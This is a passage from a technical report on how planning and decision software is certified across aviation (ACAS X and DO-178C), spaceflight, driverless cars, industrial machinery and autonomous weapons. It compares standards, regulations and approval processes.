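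ARP4754B, the standard for developing whole aircraft systems, lets designers address a catastrophic hazard with two independent parts, one developed to Level A and the other to Level C. In principle, an onboard planner could be developed to Level C and a simple monitor to Level A. ASTM F3269 gives more detailed guidance on this arrangement. The designers would have to show that no single fault, such as an error in a shared map or sensor, could defeat both parts.

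### ACAS X, a precedent for computed decisions

ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that looks up its advice in a precomputed table, is the closest thing civil aviation has to a certified planner.

Katz and colleagues trace the requirement for collision avoidance systems to two mid-air collisions, above San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos in 1986. TCAS, the first system, assumes that the pilot will react after five seconds. It projects a standard climb and a standard descent, chooses the direction that leaves more vertical distance between the aircraft, and then picks the gentlest manoeuvre that leaves enough. Many other rules handle exceptions. TCAS produced more nuisance alerts as traffic grew, but engineers found it very hard to improve. Changing one rule can affect collision risk and alert rates in ways that are hard to predict, so even small changes need extensive analysis before approval.

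The developers of ACAS X changed what people write down. They described how aircraft move, how pilots respond and how bad each outcome is, and let a computer work out the advice. In the version for large aircraft, the state of an encounter consists of the height difference, the two aircraft's vertical speeds, the time until they come close horizontally, and the advice already showing. For every state *s* and advisory *a*, the computer works out an expected cost:

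*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *c*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × min *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

Here *c* is the immediate cost, *T* is the probability that state *s*′ comes next, and the last term is the cost of the best advice from *s*′ onward. The sum runs over all possible next states. Using dynamic programming, the computer starts at the moment of closest approach, where the outcome is known, and works backwards one second at a time.

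Suppose, with invented numbers, that a collision carries a penalty of 10,000 and an alert a penalty of 1. If the chance of collision is 1 in 1,000 without an alert and 1 in 10,000 with one, the expected penalty is 10 without an alert and 2 with one, so the system alerts. If both chances are one-twentieth as large, the expected penalties are 0.5 and 1.05, so the system does not alert.

The costs are therefore safety requirements, even though they look like settings. If someone raised the cost of an alert to 10, the pilots in the first case would hear no alert. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013), in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, treat this tuning as a distinct problem, where the logic must suit pilots and controllers as well as prevent collisions. The weights in a planner that trades risk against productivity need the same attention.

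Because its sensors are imperfect, ACAS X cannot determine the exact state in flight. It keeps a set of weighted possible states, whereas TCAS works from a single best estimate. ACAS X looks up the cost of each possible advisory in each state, averages those costs by weight, and issues the advisory with the lowest average.

### How people checked the table

The developers expected early on that certification would still rest on simulation and flight tests, but that reviewers would have to examine the aircraft model and the costs as well as the finished logic.

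Simulations start from encounters that are already dangerous, drawn from statistical models of recorded radar tracks. The usual measure is the risk ratio, the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. A near mid-air collision means two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. If 2,000 of a million simulated encounters ended that way without the system and 200 with it, the ratio would be 0.1. Analysts also count the collisions the system causes by moving aircraft that would have missed each other, since a low risk ratio can hide these.

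Random encounters are an inefficient way to find rare failures, so researchers also used a search program to look for the most likely sequences of events that end in a near miss despite the system's advice.

Another group used formal proof, modelling the two aircraft's continuous motion to work out regions in which following a given advisory could never lead to a near mid-air collision. They compared these regions with the whole table. They proved parts of it safe, but elsewhere they found counterexamples, in which an aircraft that followed the advice could still come too close to the other, and they passed these to the developers. The proof was useful even after simulation, but it was possible only because the table was finite and fixed. It also rests on assumptions about how pilots respond, which formal proof cannot confirm.

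### An approved standard

RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE finalised the standard for ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft, as DO-385 and ED-256 in September 2018, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness. EUROCAE has since replaced its original edition with a revised one, *MOPS for ACAS Xa with ACAS Xo Functionality* (2023). According to FAA slides, the US regulator's equipment approval for ACAS X took effect in February 2020, and the agency stopped taking new applications for TCAS II in March 2022. SAE International's *Traffic Computer, ACAS-X, and ADS-B Functionality* (2022) notes that a separate standard, DO-386, covers ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft.

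The standard includes the algorithms. GlobalSpec, which sells standards, describes a volume that gives them in the programming language Julia, along with bench tests of the collision-avoidance logic. EUROCAE (2023) explains that manufacturers may use other languages and hardware as long as they produce the intended output. Governments and researchers have already examined the decisions, so each manufacturer has to show only that its product reproduces them. DO-178C is well suited to that task.

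The benefits may be large. Autonomy Global's *ACAS X Takes Aviation Safety to a Higher Level* reports that a helicopter version of ACAS X consistently avoided the January 2025 collision over Washington when analysts applied it to that accident. However, an analysis of one past accident is weak evidence that the system would prevent others.

Developers of planning software can only partly follow the example of ACAS X. An aircraft encounter has only a handful of variables and lasts about a minute, the advice goes to a pilot, and the system is a last layer of protection behind air traffic control. Few planners will get as many years of public research or an industry standard of their own. A lookup table like the one in ACAS X also becomes impossible as problems grow, because no computer could list all the states involved in planning a 60-day observatory schedule.

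Some planning problems, however, are small enough to solve in advance and store as a table. The satellite with twenty targets has about 44 million states, so a table of next actions would take up about 44 megabytes at one byte per state. The developers could compute the table on the ground, check every entry against the safety rule, and fly the table instead of software that searches for a plan. Where this is possible, the table is probably the easiest planner to certify, and the main thing left to get right is the domain model.

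### Neural-network versions of ACAS X

Large tables are hard to store on small aircraft. A table for ACAS Xu took up more than two gigabytes, too large for much of the certified avionics hardware. In 2016 Kochenderfer and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate such a table, which reduced the storage needed by a factor of about 1,000. In their simulations, the network performed about as well as the table.

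The saving meant giving up a table that anyone could read entry by entry. A network can give odd advice between the points its makers tested. In 2017 a Stanford team that included Kochenderfer published Reluplex, a program that proves properties of neural networks, and tried it on 45 networks for ACAS Xu, each with 300 internal units. Reluplex proved that the networks it examined in one case would never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching, within set ranges of distance and speed. It also found an input for which one network violated a property the team expected to hold.

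Such proofs cover single pieces of advice. Avoiding a collision takes a series of them, with a pilot or autopilot responding to each, and it is harder to show that the whole series is safe. In 2021, a French team proposed using the network but keeping parts of the original table for the regions where the network could go wrong.

The International Federation of Airworthiness writes that modern implementations compress the table with deep neural networks, but the best-documented work is on research versions for unmanned aircraft. A developer should therefore not cite the approval of ACAS Xa as a precedent for certifying a neural network.

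### NASA's software classes

Spacecraft have no equivalent of the FAA to license them for flight safety as airliners have, so the agency or customer usually sets the rules. NASA's are in NPR 7150.2, which grades software by its purpose:

| Class | Software | A planner in this class |
|---|---|---|
| A | Space systems that carry people | One that manages power on a crewed spacecraft |
| B | Software that an uncrewed mission needs for its main goals, or that large research aircraft depend on | One that schedules a rover's day |
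| C | Mission support and secondary goals | One that suggests observations for a minor instrument |
| D | Basic science and engineering | A laboratory prototype |
| E | Early concepts and small research projects | A student's experiment |
| F | Office and business computing | None |

A planner on the ground or in space can be in Class B, because the classification depends on whether the mission relies on the planner.

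As well as assigning a class, engineers use the assurance standard NASA-STD-8739.8 to decide whether software is safety-critical, meaning that it can contribute to a hazard, or controls or detects one. Safety-critical code must meet the same strict coverage rule as Level A software under DO-178C. NASA also asks engineers to keep each function in that code below a set complexity limit, or to justify exceeding it.

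Several of the rules for safety-critical software were written for commands from people or fixed programs, but they also fit a planner well. The software must check that the right conditions hold before it carries out a hazardous command, and it must reject commands that arrive in a dangerous order. No single software event may set off a hazard, and the software must be able to put the machine into a safe state. On the satellite, the executive must therefore confirm that the cover is closed before a turn, whatever the plan contains. A design that let one bad plan burn out the camera would probably violate these rules.

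NASA's software handbook adds that projects must validate software on the real machine or on a high-fidelity simulation, normally with the same processor, timing and memory. This matters more for a planner than for most software, because a search that finds a plan in one second on a desktop computer may take minutes on a spacecraft's slower processor and reach its time limit.

### The European space rules

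The main ECSS standards are E-ST-40 for software engineering and Q-ST-80 for software assurance. They place software in four categories:

| Category | Worst effect | Code the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as loss of life | Every condition within every decision |
| B | Critical, such as loss of the mission | Every decision |
| C | Major damage to the mission | As agreed with the customer |
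| D | Minor | As agreed with the customer |

ECSS reserves "catastrophic" mainly for harm to people, other spacecraft or the environment. It therefore classes a dead battery that ends an uncrewed mission as only "critical", although many teams would call it catastrophic. Anyone comparing evidence from European and American suppliers should look at each failure's effects rather than its severity label.

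Categories A and B also require verification by an independent organisation. A project may lower the software's category by one if something else would prevent the harm, for example a hardware circuit that switches off the instruments when the battery runs low. This gives designers a strong reason to put a simple safeguard beside a planner.

Neither NASA nor ECSS has a separate category for software that makes its own decisions. The ECSS scale of autonomy, from E1 to E4, describes how a spacecraft operates and does not determine the software's category. ECSS has published a handbook on machine learning, but a planner with a hand-written model falls under the general standards. Those standards specify how carefully a team must work but give little guidance on when a domain model is complete or how many planning problems to test, so the customer and the supplier have to settle those questions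 in the contract.

### The new rules for AI in aviation

Aviation authorities are now writing rules for AI, and most of them leave search-based planners out.

| Document | Status in late 2026 | What it covers | Does it cover a search-based planner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft | Models trained in advance on labelled examples, up to Level C | No |
| EASA's proposal NPA 2025-07 | Comments closed in March; second proposal to follow | Supervised and unsupervised machine learning | Not yet |
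| EASA's concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Comments closed in August | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation | Probably, but it is not binding |
| FAA roadmap | Version I, 2024 | AI that has learned, or goes on learning, in aircraft | No separate method; existing rules apply |

ARP6983 and ED-324 are the American and European names of a single standard for machine learning in aircraft and air traffic systems. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, after a first ballot that drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, now lists the document as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. The first edition excludes models that keep learning in service. It also excludes reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method used to train many learned planners. EUROCAE plans a study of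 that gap for June 2027. DO-178C still covers software without machine learning.

Oddly, the new standard covers a neural network that copies the ACAS X table but not the original table. The network learns from labelled examples, while the dynamic programming that produced the table uses none. If the hazard analysis puts the network above Level C, the new standard excludes it too, and neither standard gives it a clear route to approval.

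European aviation rules for AI may soon cover planners. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* presents a definition of "logic- and knowledge-based" AI that includes search and optimisation methods, which would cover most planners. EASA's first proposal left that branch for later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. The concept paper that EASA (2026) released in June includes it as symbolic AI, but a concept paper only sets out the agency's thinking. Ryan's (2026) *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that by September EASA had not yet published its responses to comments on the first proposal or released the second, which will apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

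A team can seek certification for a planner before all this is finished. According to EASA's 2023 roadmap, the agency was already applying earlier concept papers to real projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for one product.

By contrast, the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* makes it a principle to use existing requirements and methods except where they prove inadequate. It distinguishes AI that has finished learning and stays fixed in service from AI that continues to learn. It describes ACAS X as a product of machine learning, whereas Katz and colleagues class it as dynamic programming. Europe could therefore treat a planner as AI that needs special assurance while the US treats the same planner as software.

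### Are the older rules enough for a planner?

According to SAE International and EUROCAE, the older rules assume that engineers work from knowledge rather than data, that people design software so that others can understand it, and that source code traces to functional requirements. Machine learning breaks all three assumptions. Those who think the older rules are enough can argue that a planner satisfies them, because engineers wrote the engine and the domain model, a specialist can read both, and every condition can be traced to a requirement. Engineers can also make a planner produce the same plan every time it receives the same input. On this view, planners need good engineering under DO-178C, and a special regime would add cost and delay to a technology that is easier to inspect than any neural network. The FAA's general rules for aircraft equipment support this view, since they require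 a system to do its job without unacceptable hazard, whatever technique it uses.

The opposing view is that the older rules focus on the wrong thing. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unofficial guide to EASA's concept paper, reports that the agency separates knowledge-based systems from traditional programs with hand-written rules because a reasoning engine draws its own conclusions. The agency would therefore ask for evidence that the knowledge itself is correct and complete. On this view, a planner could meet all 71 objectives for Level A even if nobody had shown that its model describes the real machine, or that the planner finds plans in the situations that matter most.

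DO-178C is adequate for the planning engine's code, the executive and a plan validator. It is weak on the domain model and on how the search behaves across many problems, although a careful team can build on its rules for parameter data. The weakness matters most when an applicant does only what the standard literally requires. A certification authority may accept that, so the customer should ask for the missing evidence in the contract: a trace from every condition in the model to a separate requirement, a measure of how well the tests cover the model, and results on how often the planner fails to find a plan in time.

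A third approach would replace the long list of objectives with a direct argument that the system has three Overarching Properties, which researchers and regulators developed as an alternative to standards such as DO-178C. The stated behaviour must be what people want, the system must carry it out correctly under foreseeable conditions, and anything extra in the system must do no unacceptable harm. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) applies these properties to a learned system at the highest assurance level. They suit a planner well because the first property covers whether the requirements and the model are right, which DO-178C leaves mostly to others. However, a short list leaves the applicant and the regulator much more to argue about, and neither has many finished examples to follow.

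## Standards and law for driverless vehicles, industrial machines and weapons

Planning software for a car, a factory or an army may fall under several documents at once, and their legal force varies. A technical standard is voluntary unless a law, a contract or an assessor requires it. A regulation binds everyone who sells in its territory. A military directive binds the armed forces that issued it and applies to suppliers through their contracts. Few of these documents mention planners by name, but most set some requirements for software that chooses actions.

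### Two kinds of failure on one left turn

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics, deals with harm from malfunctions. For each dangerous malfunction, engineers rate how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction could cause it, and how easily someone could avoid it. Together the ratings give a level from A to D, with D the most demanding. A fault that made a driverless car swing across oncoming traffic would be rated D, because the crash could kill, cars meet oncoming traffic on most trips, and nobody inside could intervene.

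ISO 21448, the standard for "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), deals with harm from a function that works as designed but is inadequate for the situation.

An unprotected turn, which crosses oncoming traffic with no signal to hold that traffic back, shows the difference. Suppose a driverless car is waiting to turn left where traffic drives on the right, and an oncoming car is 60 metres away. The planner assumes that other drivers keep to the 50 km/h limit, so it expects the oncoming car to arrive in 4.3 seconds. The turn takes four seconds, so the planner starts it. But the oncoming car is doing 70 km/h and arrives in 3.1 seconds, before the turn is finished.

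The planner chose a manoeuvre that its model allowed, but the model was wrong about other drivers. Nothing has malfunctioned. If the developers rebuilt the planner to level D, its documentation would improve, but it would still make the same turn.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets a safety margin for this manoeuvre. It assumes that the oncoming driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at no more than 3 m/s². At a speed of *v* metres per second, that driver needs 1.5*v* + *v*²/6 metres to stop. At 50 km/h this is 53 metres, so the planner's 60 metres looks sufficient. At 70 km/h it is 92 metres, and the driver would have to brake about twice as hard as the rule assumes. A planner can therefore break the rule even when its own calculations satisfy it, if it takes the oncoming car's speed to be 50 km/h when it is actually 70 km/h.

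The five types of planning failure divide between the two standards roughly as follows:

| Failure | On the turn | Standard that mainly covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence failure | The planner runs out of time halfway across | ISO 26262 if a bug slowed it down; ISO 21448 if the junction was too busy for the design |
| Engine error | A bug produces a path that the planner's own model rules out | ISO 26262 |
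| Model error | The planner assumes that everyone keeps to the speed limit | ISO 21448 |
| Requirements error | Nobody required the car to allow for a motorcycle hidden behind a van | ISO 21448 |
| Execution error | The steering motor sticks | ISO 26262 |

If Fox and colleagues are right that most planning errors are in domain models, then most fall under ISO 21448, and a supplier who offers only an ISO 26262 certificate for a planner has left out most of the evidence.

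ISO 21448 sorts driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers change the function to make known hazardous situations safer, for example by dropping the assumption about speed or barring unprotected turns on fast roads. They also have to search for hazardous situations that nobody has thought of, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard does not specify how many situations are enough.

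Both standards are voluntary, and a manufacturer's own staff can judge compliance if they are independent enough of the project. In Europe the standards are hard to avoid in practice, because the Commission's regulation requires assessors of driverless systems to be competent in both.

### UL 4600 and the newer road standards

UL 4600 is a voluntary American standard for vehicles without a human driver. It requires the developer to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe. The standard lists many topics that the argument must cover, including planning, and developers must justify leaving out any important ones. An independent assessor then checks the case. The standard doesn't set a stopping distance or a pass mark for any manoeuvre.

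UL 4600 also requires the developer to take measurements in service that would reveal a false claim. For the left turn, the developer might claim that the planner always leaves enough room, and then count how often its turns force other drivers to brake hard. The count is a good test of a planning model because it doesn't depend on the planner's assumptions. The weakness of the standard is that an assessor can confirm that the argument covers planning without being able to tell whether the argument's assumptions are true.

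ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components. It deals mostly with machine learning, including how developers choose and check training data. In a vehicle whose planner uses a hand-written model, the standard matters mainly for the learned software that predicts what other road users will do.

ISO/TS 5083 gives guidance on the whole vehicle, from design to monitoring after release. According to BSI's *Road vehicles. Safety for automated driving systems. Design, verification and validation*, it applies to level 3 cars, which may ask a person to take over, and level 4 cars, which need no such help within their limits. It exempts systems that were already in use or under development when it was published in 2025, so it does not apply to older planners.

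### European type approval

In the EU, an approval authority must approve the design of a driverless system before the manufacturer can sell it. The Commission's regulation covers manoeuvre planning but excludes trip scheduling and the choice of destinations and waypoints. It therefore doesn't cover software that assigns robotaxis to customers, even if that software sends a car down a road the car handles badly. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the definitions in March to explicitly include real-time planning and decisions about when to overtake or change lanes.

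Several requirements are specific enough to test a planner against. If another vehicle cuts in while the driverless one is closing on it at 60 km/h, the driverless vehicle must avoid a collision whenever there are at least 1.64 seconds left before impact. If the driverless vehicle carries standing passengers, the threshold is 3.63 seconds, a figure based on braking at only 2.4 m/s² in this situation. The regulation in effect fixes a trade-off between throwing passengers to the floor and hitting the vehicle in front, which a developer might otherwise have set through a number in the planner's objective function.

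The regulation also limits what that function may contain. In an unavoidable choice between lives, the system must not weigh people by personal characteristics, and it must not put the lives of people inside the vehicle above those of people outside. A planner could break the second rule without anyone intending it, for example if its penalty for uncomfortable braking were too large compared with its penalty for endangering a pedestrian. Reviewers should therefore ask to see the weights and the reasons for them.

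The manufacturer submits a description of the system, a hazard analysis and its test results, and the authority audits the manufacturer's safety management. The authority must also conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests, so simulation alone is never enough. The safety-management certificate lasts at most three years. Manufacturers must report changes to the sensors or to anything that affects the certificate, and the authority then decides whether new checks are necessary.

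The regulation leaves the overall standard of safety more open. It suggests an acceptable rate of one death per 10 million hours of operation, but *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (2024), the Commission's guidance edited by Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, stresses that this figure is only an example. The manufacturer sets the criterion, chooses the comparable human-driven services and has to justify both. The authority should examine the choice of services closely, since a lenient comparison can make a mediocre planner look safe.

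No manufacturer can demonstrate the suggested rate by test driving before release. Doing so would take about 30 million hours of driving without a death, by the rule used earlier for clean tests. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles, each running ten hours a day, would need five and a half years.

Under the EU's small-series scheme, a manufacturer may register up to 1,500 vehicles of one type each year. The March amendment made it possible to lift this limit, but only for automated parking. Cars using that function may not exceed 30 km/h and must avoid collisions with anything that crosses or cuts into their path. Automated parking is a sensible place to start because a car at that speed can usually stop, which gives it a fallback when the planning software has no plan.

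### The UN rules of 2026

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first worldwide rules for fully driverless vehicles. The rules come in two versions because countries belong to two different agreements. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use type approval and accept each other's approvals. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that an approved vehicle from one of these countries can be sold in the others without further controls. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for a group that includes the United States, China and Canada. These countries have to write it into their own law, and AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* notes that they may let manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

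Regulation No. 185 was still pending in early December. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the text on 30 July. The regulation takes effect six months after that unless more than a fifth of the parties object, so the likely date is the end of January 2027.

Both versions require manufacturers to run a safety management system, test their vehicles credibly, and provide structured evidence that the risk is not unreasonable. Manufacturers must also monitor the vehicles in service and fit them with data storage, according to Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026). The drafts rely more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass marks, according to the forum's records collected by GlobalAutoRegs. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also describes the safety case as central to the approach.

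Relying on a safety case suits planning software. An authority would learn little from a fixed list of test manoeuvres about software that composes a new trajectory several times a second, and developers would soon tune the planner to the list. But the result also depends on who reads the safety case. One authority may accept an assumption about oncoming traffic that another would reject, and mutual recognition still obliges the stricter country to accept the vehicle. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) records that officials are drafting common guidance to reduce such differences. Until authorities have worked through some real cases, a buyer should probably read the safety case as well as the certificate.

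### Britain and the United States

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes the government responsible for authorising self-driving vehicles. To be authorised, a vehicle must be able to travel safely and legally without a person monitoring it. Ministers must set safety principles that aim for at least the standard of careful and competent human drivers. Once a vehicle is authorised, a named company is responsible for how it drives. Giving the government false or incomplete safety information can be a crime.

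The Act leaves most of the technical detail to later regulations, and the government has planned to start the full scheme in the second half of 2027. The British engineering company HORIBA MIRA (2023) had advised against prescriptive approval for low-speed automated vehicles because methods were changing fast and there was no standard way to assure safety. It proposed a safety case report to the regulator instead. In *UN automated driving regulation*, Gardner (2026) expects the UN rules to help make such vehicles possible in Britain.

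The United States does not require federal approval before a vehicle is sold. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards for equipment such as brakes and lights, but no federal standard covers how well software chooses a manoeuvre. Some states require permits for driverless operation. Federal regulators act mainly after release, when they can demand crash reports, investigate defects and require recalls. The US supports the global regulation, but it would apply there only if the US adopted it through its own rule-making.

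A planner can therefore reach some American roads with much less outside review than it would need in Europe. Its developer carries more of the legal risk if the planner is defective, which gives a large company a strong incentive to avoid defects. The incentive is weaker for a start-up that is short of money.

### Factories and warehouses

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic systems that keep machinery and plants safe. It grades each safety function by how rarely it must fail:

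| Safety integrity level | Dangerous failures of a function in constant use | Failures of a function that acts only when needed | Using AI to correct faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Fewer than 1 in 100,000 hours | Fewer than 1 in 10 demands | No recommendation either way |
| SIL 2 | Fewer than 1 in 1 million hours | Fewer than 1 in 100 | Not recommended |
| SIL 3 | Fewer than 1 in 10 million hours | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 | Not recommended |
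| SIL 4 | Fewer than 1 in 100 million hours | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 | Not recommended |

The last column comes from the standard's table of techniques for designing software. It covers software that reasons about a fault as it happens and works out a correction, as a planner does when it replans after a fault. It doesn't cover a planner that schedules normal work. Developers who use a technique marked "not recommended" must record their reasons and agree them with the assessor, so the entry is not a ban on AI, though people often quote it as one. The advice still makes sense for planners because fault recovery is hard to test.

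Most factories can keep the planner out of the safety function. Suppose a planner routes a driverless forklift around a warehouse, and a laser scanner stops the truck when someone is too close. If the planner sends the truck toward a person once a year, and the company wants no more than one collision in 5,000 years, the scanner may fail at most once in 5,000 demands, which requires SIL 3. If the planner made this mistake once in ten years, SIL 2 would be enough.

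IEC 61508 limits this reasoning by barring developers from claiming that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years of continuous running, unless they have also developed it as a safety system. However good the planner's record, the scanner must provide the rest of the required risk reduction. A buyer should also confirm that the scanner can stop the truck without going through the planner's computer.

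The standard is voluntary, though customers and insurers often insist on it. The higher the level, the more independent the assessor must be.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report of 2024, offers a way to decide how much of this applies to AI. It sorts uses of AI by their effect on safety:

- Level A: the AI is part of the safety system.
- Level B: engineers use the AI only to develop that system.
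- Level C: the AI is outside the safety system but can affect how often the system has to act.
- Level D: the designers have isolated the AI so that it has no effect on safety.

The forklift's planner is at level C because each bad route places a demand on the scanner. The report also sorts the technology into three classes, according to whether existing safety methods are sufficient for it, sufficient with additions, or insufficient. A search-based planner with a fixed, readable model probably belongs in the first class and a learned planner in the second or third. The report's advice is not binding, but the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series is meant to turn it into requirements, with guidance and worked examples.

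### The Machinery Regulation and the AI Act

The EU's Machinery Regulation is a law that applies from 20 January 2027. Manufacturers assess most machines themselves, but they must involve an outside body if machine learning gives a safety function "self-evolving behaviour". It is debatable whether that phrase covers a network that stops learning before sale. A planner with a hand-written model does not evolve in this sense, so the manufacturer can usually assess the machine alone, even if the model is wrong.

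If a machine's control system evolves, the regulation requires that the machine never act outside its defined task and space, that it record data on its safety-related decisions, and that people be able to correct it at any time. Buyers of any planner should put the same three requirements in the contract. The regulation also requires that a supervisor be able to stop self-driving mobile machines remotely.

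Anyone who changes a machine after sale takes on the manufacturer's duties if the manufacturer did not foresee the change and it creates a new hazard or a greater risk that calls for new protection. This applies to digital changes too. A factory that edits a planner's domain model to let a robot arm reach into a walkway could therefore become legally responsible for the machine.

The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" AI, such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Its definition of AI covers systems that reason from encoded knowledge, which probably includes most planners. A planner inside a machine is high-risk only if it is a safety component and the machine needs outside assessment, so the forklift's planner would not normally qualify. A planner used as a safety component in running a power grid or a water supply would be high-risk.

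The AI Act's high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026 for listed uses such as power grids and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The EU's Digital Omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, moves these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The negotiations on the Omnibus also dealt with the overlap between the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation, so a machine builder should check which of the two governs a given component. The high-risk duties do not apply directly to cars, which have their own approval rules, and the Act exempts systems built solely for military use.

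### Human judgement over weapons

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action, as well as semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected.

Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander may exercise this judgement beforehand, by deciding where a weapon may operate, for how long and against what, so a person need not approve each shot. In planning software, those decisions become limits in the domain model, and an error in entering them can remove the human judgement without anyone noticing. The weapon must also stay within the commander's intended time and area. If it cannot, it must stop or request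 further instructions.

The directive calls for rigorous verification and validation and for realistic tests, including tests against an enemy who adapts. It defines failure more broadly than ISO 26262 does. The original 2012 version included jamming, decoys and unexpected battlefield situations among the causes of failure, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A planner that an enemy tricks into attacking the wrong vehicle has failed under this definition, even if every component worked.

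Senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces field it. Army Recognition's *US DoD updates autonomy in weapons system directive* lists exemptions, including systems that defend a base or ship against sudden attack under an operator's supervision. A weapon derived from an approved one needs a new review if its algorithms, mission, targets or surroundings differ substantially. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision added a full-page flowchart of these decisions but no major new limits.

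Much military planning software falls outside these reviews. Unarmed vehicles are exempt, and so is a planner that proposes targets for an officer to choose from. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a list of 40 targets may exercise little judgement. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the whole chain from sensor to strike should itself count as a weapon system, which would bring much of this software within the directive.

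In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it annually thereafter, according to CSIS. That put the deadline at 3 September. While the update was pending, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued that people routinely confuse the existing categories and that the department should tighten them. A contractor should confirm which version applies before building a case on the 2023 definitions.

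Political pressure mostly favours faster approval. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports on a November memo meant to shorten the approval of counter-drone weapons. There is a good case for making these weapons autonomous, because drones can arrive faster than a person can pick targets. Many would also qualify for the exemption for defensive systems, in which case testing has to provide most of the assurance.

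### Grading military software by its control

MIL-STD-882E, the US military's system safety standard, grades software by both the severity of a hazard and how much control the software has over it. Of the standards covered here, it comes closest to rating a planner by its authority. Contracts make it binding. The table applies it to a driverless supply truck that could run over a soldier (a catastrophic hazard) or injure one less severely (a critical hazard).

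| Control category | On the truck | Level if catastrophic | Level if critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | The planner drives, and nothing else can step in before an accident | 1 | 1 |
| Semi-autonomous | An independent radar has time to stop the truck | 1 | 2 |
| Redundant fault-tolerant | A second controller must complete each command, and there are several independent safeguards | 2 | 3 |
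| Influential | The planner suggests a route to a human driver | 3 | 4 |
| No safety impact | The planner schedules the truck's cleaning | 5 | 5 |

At level 1, engineers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code for safety and run in-depth safety tests. At level 2 they can skip the code analysis, and at level 3 they can skip the design analysis as well. Level 4 requires only safety-specific tests. If a project skips work that its level requires, it must record the resulting risk, and an official of suitable rank has to accept it.

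Under MIL-STD-882E, adding a single independent radar does not lower the software's level for a catastrophic hazard, whereas under ECSS it could lower the software's category. The severity scales also differ. MIL-STD-882E classifies a loss of $10 million or more as catastrophic, so a planner that could destroy an expensive uncrewed satellite gets a higher severity grade than under ECSS.

The standard fits a planner's authority well but its domain model poorly. It does not specify whether the model counts as design or code, so a project at level 2 could classify it as code and skip analysing it. The contract should prohibit this.

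Britain's JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive published in November 2024, applies to AI across defence, including office software. Project teams must assess ethical as well as safety risks, name the people responsible, and keep evidence that the system is reliable and that its users understand it well enough. Senior officers responsible for AI oversee this work, and the riskiest projects need approval at a higher level. The directive applies throughout a system's life, including when a team puts the system to a new use. Unlike MIL-STD-882E, it doesn't specify how much analysis a planner needs based on its degree of control, so it is best used with a safety standard that does.

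### Who approves, and when

| Sector | Who approves | On what evidence | Before or after release | What triggers a new review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil aircraft | Aviation authority | Objectives met under DO-178C and related standards | Before | A change to the approved design or software |
| Spacecraft | The agency or customer | NASA or ECSS requirements, as agreed | Before launch | A software change or a new phase of the mission |
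| Driverless vehicles, EU | National approval authority | Safety concept, hazard analysis, company audit and witnessed tests | Before, with reports from service | Changes to sensors or approved software; expiry of the safety-management certificate |
| Driverless vehicles, UN Regulation 185 | One country's authority, with recognition by the others | Safety case, company audit and tests | Before, with monitoring in service | Relevant design changes; safety problems in service |
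| Driverless vehicles, Great Britain | The government | Evidence that the vehicle drives safely and legally | Before, with monitoring in use | A change to the vehicle or a breach of its conditions |
| Driverless vehicles, US | The manufacturer certifies; some states issue permits | Compliance with equipment standards | Mostly after | Crashes or a suspected defect |
| Industrial machines, EU | The manufacturer, or an outside body for self-evolving safety functions | Risk assessment and technical file | Before | A substantial modification |
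| Weapons, US | Senior defence officials, unless exempt | Verification, realistic tests and legal review | Before development and again before fielding | A substantial change in algorithms, mission, targets or surroundings |
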